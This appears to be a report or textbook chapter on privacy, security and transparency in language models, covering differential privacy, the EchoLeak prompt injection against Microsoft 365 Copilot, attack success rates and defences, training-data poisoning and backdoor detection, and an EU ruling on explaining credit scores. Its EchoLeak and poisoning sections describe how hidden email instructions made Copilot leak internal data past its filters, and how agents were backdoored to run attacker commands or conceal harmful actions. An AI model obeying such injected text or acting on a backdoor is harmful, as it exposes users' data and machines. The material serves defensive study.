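Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion weights, was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start when it was released in 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The developers tested about a million training passages and found none that the model had memorised, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model has memorised nothing. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, which could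 mean several hundred thousand memorised passages in the 13 trillion tokens of training text.

The guarantee also protects only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 780 words, rather than a person. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate record. For a text with seven copies, the guarantee weakens to an ε of about 14, which allows odds of more than a million to one. It also weakens for a phone number that appears on many web pages. Carlini and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2020. Protecting a person would require knowing which texts are about them.

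The cost in accuracy was large.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers compare it to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also had a newer design and training method. Trivia probably suffered most because private training makes it harder for a model to learn anything that appears in only a few documents, whether it is an obscure fact or a private detail. The same effect can make a private model less accurate for small groups of people. VaultGemma also makes more factual mistakes when it writes freely. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports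 that its average factual accuracy on science topics is 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

A less demanding option is to apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on sensitive records. This protects those records, but not anything the model memorised earlier. Developers can also apply it to retrieval, where an assistant looks up documents to answer a question, but *ScoreShield* (2026) shows that this can make answers less accurate than using no documents at all. In one set-up with Gemma 3 12B, the assistant answered about 46% of questions correctly without documents and 55% with non-private retrieval. With private retrieval at ε = 1 or 10, accuracy fell to around 40%. It recovered only at ε = 100, where the privacy guarantee is meaningless.

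### Whether the weights contain personal data

EU data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous information. If a model's weights contain personal data, whoever holds the model may have to answer requests to see, correct or erase it. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, when a model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each one separately. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data from it.

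Companies had hoped for a more definite opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and expects national authorities to reach different conclusions. A few months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that language models store no personal data.

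Developers take a similar position, mostly when discussing copyright. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI telling the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google saying much the same. Google's VaultGemma developers say in a footnote that a model memorises "attributes" of its training data, which in certain cases make it "statistically able to generate such training data".

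A compressed or encrypted file can contain personal data even though nobody can open it and read a phone number there, and the same can be true of a model's weights. Nasr and colleagues point out that a model with 6 billion weights could produce nearly a gigabyte of its training text, which must be stored in the model. They estimate that this text took up about a tenth of the model's capacity. The developers' argument is stronger for details that a model can guess, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, because a correct guess doesn't show that anything was stored.

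Courts have so far dealt with the question mainly under copyright law. Ahmed and colleagues describe a German ruling, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which found that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026. Two US judgments found that training can be fair use, but in neither case had the plaintiffs shown that they could extract much of their work. None of these rulings decides what counts as personal data, though the German court's reasoning would make it harder to argue that weights contain only numbers.

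The EDPB's test depends on how likely extraction is, so its result can differ from that of a test of what a model has stored. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that, for some books, a probability of 10⁻²⁷ was enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a 50-token passage. Nobody would ever see such a passage by sampling the model's output, so the model could still count as anonymous even if the passage contained personal details. That seems reasonable as long as the model doesn't change. But fine-tuning can make a model readily produce text that it almost never produced before, so an authority should also test the model after customers have fine-tuned it.

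## Security: hidden instructions in an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by looking up emails, documents and chats that the employee is allowed to see, and it is supposed to keep that material inside the company. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot send out internal data by emailing one of its users. The recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) calls it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

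EchoLeak is a case of prompt injection, since the email contained instructions that Copilot followed. Unlike data poisoning, this leaves the model itself unchanged.

### Discovery and repair

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and then completed the repair on its own servers. Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025. Its cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a repair. He said it took that long partly because the problem was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

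The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both ratings are based on an easy attack that needs no account and could expose highly confidential data. Microsoft's rating is higher because Microsoft also counted effects beyond Copilot and a small risk that an attacker could alter data.

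Microsoft said that it had dealt with the issue "before our customers were impacted". Three days after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Customers could hardly have checked this themselves, because the attack also hid where the instructions had come from. Microsoft made the repair on its side, so customers had nothing to install. In Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Gruss said that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations exposed until the repair.

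In 2026 Microsoft disclosed at least two more flaws that could leak information from Copilot, in *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. It had already fixed both. Its description of the first is almost the same as that of EchoLeak.

### How the data could get out

The attacker's email would combine instructions for Copilot with text on a subject employees often ask about, such as leave or onboarding. When the recipient later asked Copilot about that subject, its search would find the email and add it to the model's input, along with internal documents and earlier chats. The model would then follow the attacker's instructions and put private data into a web address on the attacker's server. Any program that requested that address would send the data to the server.

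"Zero-click" is slightly misleading if it suggests that the user does nothing. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but SecurityWeek's more detailed *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* says that the user's question triggered the attack. This would not have hindered an attacker much, because it is easy to guess what new employees ask about.

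The attack got past all of Microsoft's safeguards along this path: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, software that removed links and images from answers, and a browser policy that restricted which sites could receive data. Ordinary access rights didn't help, because Copilot was working for an employee who was entitled to see the data.

### Why there is no cure like the one for SQL injection

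Security engineers have seen a similar problem before, in SQL injection. Many websites store their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into a command. If a visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database may run it and return everyone's records.

SQL injection has a structural cure, the parameterised query. The site sends the database a command with a blank for the name, and sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types only as a name.

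A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, with no separate record of who wrote each part. A developer can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers are also tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix, which may never exist. David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with wide privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for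 them. Developers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only reduce the risk from a language model and should not use one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

### What a 1% success rate means

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. Even at 0.1% per attempt, it is 18%.

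Real attempts are not independent. This table compares the formula with published results for two older Anthropic models, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
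| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overstates the risk because some tasks are easy to attack and others are very hard, and repeated attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that attacks on any task succeed once in a hundred attempts. It could also mean that attacks always succeed on one task in a hundred and never on the rest, which is safer only until an attacker finds the vulnerable task.

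Whether attempts are independent also matters less to an attacker with many targets. If someone sends an email to a thousand Copilot users and each copy has a 1% chance of working, the expected number of leaks is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent. Trying again takes the attacker little effort, though each attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so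 participants weren't running out of ideas. They could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Models have quickly become better at resisting known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 model, released in September, gives results from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from its competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

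However, Anthropic warns that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also reports a test with an adaptive attacker, a program Gray Swan trained to improve its attacks on 40 coding tasks. The program practised against earlier Claude models, then attacked the newer models 200 times on each task. All the figures here are for models that reason before they act.

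| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success | The same, with detection filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

On the coding tasks in the fixed benchmark, 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.3% of the time. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on the benchmark as a whole but did much worse against the adaptive attacker, so a deployer that chose a coding agent by the benchmark alone could pick the more vulnerable one. The adaptive test is harsher than real life, since few attackers can practise on the same tasks they will attack.

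More capable models don't necessarily resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded somewhat less often against models with higher scores on hard science questions, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. More training examples don't always help either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

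### Detection filters

A filter checks incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the adaptive test, Anthropic's filters cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the attacker still compromised 18 of the 40 tasks. Safeguards did better in a browser test of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, cutting the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

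Filters made for other purposes help less. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers built for chatbots on cases where attacks often worked, and about 44% of attacks still succeeded. Stricter wording in the agent's instructions worked better, cutting the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models lost more usefulness than others.

Like hospital alerts, filters can also produce mostly false alarms when the events they detect are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, of which 10 contain an attack, and its filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 9 attacks and flags about 1,000 harmless emails. If the company blocks every flagged email, it loses the harmless ones too. If staff check them instead, they will find an attack in fewer than one in a hundred.

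### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The other controls assume that some injections will succeed. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) blames the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent should not have all three at once unless something outside the model checks what it does. Removing any one of them prevents the theft but limits what the agent can do.

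| Ingredient | In EchoLeak | How to remove it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Internal documents and chats | Give the agent no internal files while it reads outside email | Answers that combine the two |
| Untrusted content | The attacker's email | Leave email from outside out of its searches | Help with customers' and suppliers' messages |
| A way out | A web address containing the data | Block every address not on an approved list | Links and images from other sites |

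For Copilot, restricting the outward channel (the third row) looks least disruptive, since most questions about internal documents don't need links to unknown sites. Microsoft already had controls of this kind, so the difficulty is finding every route by which data can leave. The rule also covers only data theft. An agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do damage without private data or an outward channel.

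Least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access its task needs, also applies to these cases. David C recommends a simple version, taken from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger search its files or issue refunds, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to do those things either. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because the same attack could override an instruction to the model.

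An agent can also ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending a file outside the company. The request should come from ordinary software and show the actual recipient and content, because a hijacked model can describe its actions falsely, as the thousands of concealed attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition show. Confirmation works best for rare actions, since people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. It could have stopped EchoLeak only if the software had treated a web address in an answer as an outgoing message.

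David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their method, so a series of failed actions by an agent may be an early warning of an attack. A deployer can check its logs for these failures even when only the provider can repair the flaw.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, comes closest to the separation that prevents SQL injection. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send the sales figures to the person named in a client's latest email. CaMeL handles the request in three steps.

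1. A model that sees only the employee's request writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the name, look up the address, fetch the figures, send them.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only the name.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks every action against the company's rules.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the payroll, the payroll isn't sent, because the program has no step for that. The attacker can still supply a false name, but the software records that the name came from an outside email, so a rule can block the message or require the employee's approval first. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with confining an agent to approved channels. If email is an approved channel, a hijacked agent can still send secrets in a plausible-looking email.

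CaMeL's protection depends on how good its rules are, and somebody has to write them. In EchoLeak, the data would have left when Copilot displayed its answer, so a company using CaMeL would have needed a rule that treats displaying an outside link as sending data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also identifies a technical weakness in the programs' use of a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. A simpler language would allow stronger guarantees.

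CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. "Deal with whatever my clients ask for" is much harder, because the actions are supposed to depend on what the emails say. Multi-CaMeL, a version for several agents that pass work to one another, also lost some usefulness in tests. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded on one benchmark, but on another, agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with safeguards on each agent individually. Many companies would accept that loss for an agent that handles payments. Microsoft has developed a related design, FIDES, which tracks the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

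### Solved or only contained

In 2026, outside researchers still found agents that were easy to hijack. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, on long command-line tasks with attacks hidden in files, settings and program output. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%, and the models openly refused in at most 1% of cases. *LivePI* (2026) found that attacks through email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks through group chats worked on every model, which suggests that the software around the models was partly at fault.

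Newer models are still somewhat vulnerable. In November, *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the problem, but one working attack is enough to show that a model is not immune.

The best evidence that training and filters might solve the problem comes from browser tests. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, a remarkable improvement within a year. *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, in The Decoder, contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Still, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero out of 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. The attacks in Anthropic's September version of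 the browser test were also first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7.

The case for containment is stronger at present. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 40 coding tasks with its filters on, and nobody has shown how to give a language model a firm boundary between instructions and data. Better resistance is still valuable because it makes each attack harder, and it may be enough where a successful attack would do little harm. Sonnet 5 has come closest to a solution in the adaptive coding test, but its attacker had practised on older models. It would be much stronger evidence if an attacker trained directly on the newest model and still failed at every task.

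## Security: poisoned documents in training data

Data poisoning lasts longer than prompt injection, which stops working once the hostile text is gone from the model's input. The attacker plants text in the training data, and the finished model keeps what it learned from it. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Developers want to train models on web pages written by millions of strangers while preventing any of them from controlling the model.

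In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that undermines an assumption usually made in earlier studies of poisoning, that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Under that assumption, the biggest models are the safest because they train on the most text, and nobody can write even 0.1% of the internet.

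### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise.

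The researchers measured how garbled the output was by its perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably garbled output. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. In Anthropic's chart of the 250-document runs, the smallest model was the least affected, although poisoned documents made up the largest share of its training text.

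The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model.

### Why a constant number matters

This table compares the two rules for the smallest and largest of those training sets, assuming all documents are as long as the poisoned ones.

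| | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the training set | 7.1 million | 155 million |
| Poisoned documents needed, if the attack takes 0.1% of the text | 7,100 | 155,000 |
| Poisoned documents needed, if the attack takes a fixed number | 250 | 250 |

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the attacker's work grows as fast as the training set. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the work stays the same, while the developer has 22 times as many documents to check and the attacker has more places to publish.

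A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Memorisation works in a similar way. One language model memorised a random string that occurred only ten times in its training data.

Poison that merely lowers a model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fitted

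Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* are positive numbers that depend on the model and how long it has trained. Diluting the poison therefore protects a model against general damage, but apparently not against a backdoor.

The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds of getting text in through public comments. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large web archive. When they replaced existing comments with their own text in stored copies of those pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages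 gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. The researchers think automated commenting could reach that many pages, but they posted nothing on real sites, where spam protection might stop many attempts.

### Harmful behaviour and later training

Gibberish is a nuisance at worst, and 13 billion weights is far fewer than today's leading models have. Souly and colleagues also didn't put their poisoned models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

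Some evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the training data, even in attacks that do more than produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues found this when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned another to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. For the harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents fine-tuned to leak data through hidden tool calls. It also found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent misbehaved even without the trigger.

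*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most worrying extension. It poisoned only the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer, and the backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's own request, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. This is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt, which is still high for a command that could take over someone's machine.

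But this took far more than 250 documents. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about half a million documents by the researchers' own figures. The one model they trained with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, but every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for harmful actions.

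Later training worked better against poison that had no trigger. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over its rival. In their largest model, the poisoning raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%, but after clean instruction training the gap from an unpoisoned model was only 2.6 points. Larger models also kept less of the bias, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. The difference may arise because ordinary training conversations can correct a general bias but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger.

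### Who can reach the data

Attackers can poison a system at several points, and each is open to different people.

| Material | Who can reach it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page the developer collects | Until retraining, unless later training removes it |
| Fine-tuning examples | Staff, contractors and suppliers of datasets | The same |
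| Feedback, where people rate answers and the model learns to produce the preferred ones | Paid raters, and users if the developer trains on their ratings | The same |
| Documents the system looks up | Anyone who can edit the files or send an email to the company | Until someone deletes the document |

Hu and colleagues regard pretraining as especially exposed to poisoning because the public can't reach the later stages. Outsiders mostly can't reach fine-tuning, but EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, showed that a stranger can add a document to those a system looks up.

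Fine-tuning data is easier to defend. In a set of 10,000 examples with 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer who read a random 100 would probably find two or three, if they were recognisable. A reviewer of the 155 million documents in the table would have to read about 620,000 to expect to find one.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly without the trigger and a share *b* with it. If a share *t* of the test questions contain the trigger, then

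measured accuracy = (1 − *t*)*a* + *tb*.

In an ordinary test *t* is zero, so the result is *a*, however bad *b* is. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. Adding questions helps only if some happen to contain the trigger, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 possible three-token triggers.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models and likewise found negligible loss of performance on clean tasks. However, some models showed large shifts on truthfulness tests, and some became easy to jailbreak in general. Either sign is a good reason to investigate a model, but a model with neither may still have a backdoor.

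### Controls before training

*Source records and signed snapshots.* A developer can record where and when it collected each document, along with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Signing the whole list makes later tampering detectable. This would stop one known attack, in which someone buys an expired web address that a public dataset still lists and puts new text there. It can't show that a page was harmless on the day of the snapshot, because a developer can unknowingly sign poisoned text. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of the same page over time and treating newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so this only helps a developer decide where to look. A developer who finds one poisoned document can also use the records to look for others from the same source and see which models trained on them.

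*Limits on any one contributor.* Developers should cap the number of documents each contributor can supply, rather than the percentage of the text. In the larger training set above, a cap of 0.1% of the text per source would allow 155,000 documents. With a limit of 20 examples per person, an attacker would need 13 accounts to place 250. This kind of limit suits fine-tuning and feedback data, where the developer can verify contributors' identities, but not the open web, where one person can comment on thousands of sites under different names.

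*Outlier and duplicate checks.* Gibberish is easy to spot, and Graf and colleagues removed the effect of unnatural strings by having a model rewrite the training text. But about two thirds of their false claims in normal prose survived the rewriting, and Hu and colleagues' most effective poison also looked like ordinary technical writing. A duplicate check finds little if each poisoned document is worded differently, and the one in Graf and colleagues' pipeline didn't change how many comments got through. A filter also has to catch nearly all poisoned documents, because one that stops 90% of 2,500 still lets 250 through.

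False alarms matter less here than in a hospital. If a filter wrongly removed 0.1% of the 155 million documents, the developer would hardly notice the loss of those 155,000, so it can set a strict threshold. The main risk is losing a kind of text that is already scarce, such as writing in a language with few speakers.

### Controls after training

When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The Southampton University commentator Sackley therefore overstates the problem a little in writing of poisoned data that "you can't filter them out later" (*Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*). In Hu and colleagues' main result, however, the backdoor rarely showed after pretraining. It emerged during the first stage of clean training, which taught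 the model the format it would use as an agent, and the attack's success rate then stayed at about 92% through two more stages. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of these is happening, so clean training may reduce the risk but can't show that it has gone.

Trigger searches look for a backdoor's trigger in the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that gets a model to repeat memorised fragments of its training data, which often include the poisoned examples. The scanner then tests which recurring fragments change the model's behaviour abnormally. It often needs to recover only an approximate trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and raised no false alarms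 on 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a true rate of 20% could produce the same result. Backdoors are presumably rare among the models people share online. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged only 1% of the clean ones, about 8% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor. The poisoned models also got their backdoors through fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to backdoors introduced during pretraining. Microsoft (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's weights, so most customers of commercial models can't use it, and recommends it as one defence among several.

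Other trigger searches have similar gaps. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, a simple search found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on its list of candidates. Whoever runs the search must also specify what kind of misbehaviour to look for. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that examines only the model's weights. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of 16 after the attacker adapted to it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that no trigger search can find poison that works without a trigger.

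A developer can also train a second model on a trusted subset of the data and compare the two. This could expose a general bias, such as a preference for one company, without any trigger. A backdoored model will differ from the trusted one only on prompts that contain the trigger, so the developer still has to find it, though the comparison can help narrow the search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked strings resembling the trigger first for one backdoored model, but none of those strings set the backdoor off. If the trusted subset is much smaller than the full data, the second model will also be weaker, and most of the differences may reflect that.

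Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. The privilege limits that contain a hijacked email assistant would also contain one trained on poisoned data, whatever triggers the attack. These limits offer less protection when the model's text is itself harmful, such as a recommendation for a bad product or insecure code that a programmer then installs.

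## Transparency: a refused phone contract in Vienna and the right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK wanted to know how the company had reached that result, and her case went to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

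Someone who knows the reason for a refusal can correct a wrong record, dispute the decision or change whatever caused it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The regulation doesn't define "meaningful", and CK's case depended on what the word means.

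### What the company told her

Dun & Bradstreet scored CK and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It refused to say more, saying the rest was a trade secret. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain, and in October 2019 a federal court agreed that it had broken the law. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company then disclosed nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, ruled that the company had done enough. CK challenged the council's ruling in Vienna's Administrative Court.

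That court asked an expert what the company had to tell her. The expert said it had to disclose at least the data about her that went into the score (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. But an explanation that includes other people's scores can leak their data.

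The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, but the profile used for the phone contract had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

### What the Court of Justice decided

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complicated.

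The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not make sense of either.

The company can't decide for itself that a trade secret outweighs her rights. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. An Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR.

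The ruling is clearer about what CK should be able to understand than about how she could check it. The expert's formula would have been hard to read, but someone could have used it to recalculate her score. A plain summary is easier to read but also easier to get wrong. The CJEU did say that the company had to explain any difference between the "actual" profile and the one CK had seen. The Vienna court had to establish whether there was one, since, as the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out, the CJEU doesn't decide the dispute itself.

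CK's case involves three separate failures, and each needs a different control.

| Failure | In CK's case | Control |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The company cites a trade secret | A duty to answer, and a court that examines the secret |
| An explanation nobody can use | The formula, if CK had received nothing else | A plain account of which data mattered and what would have changed the result |
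| An explanation that is false to the model | A very good rating and "equal weighting", if the model in fact worked differently | A comparison with the model itself |

A false explanation can do more harm than none, because the person who receives it doesn't know that the real reason is missing and may spend a year fixing a problem that didn't affect the decision.

### When a score is itself a decision

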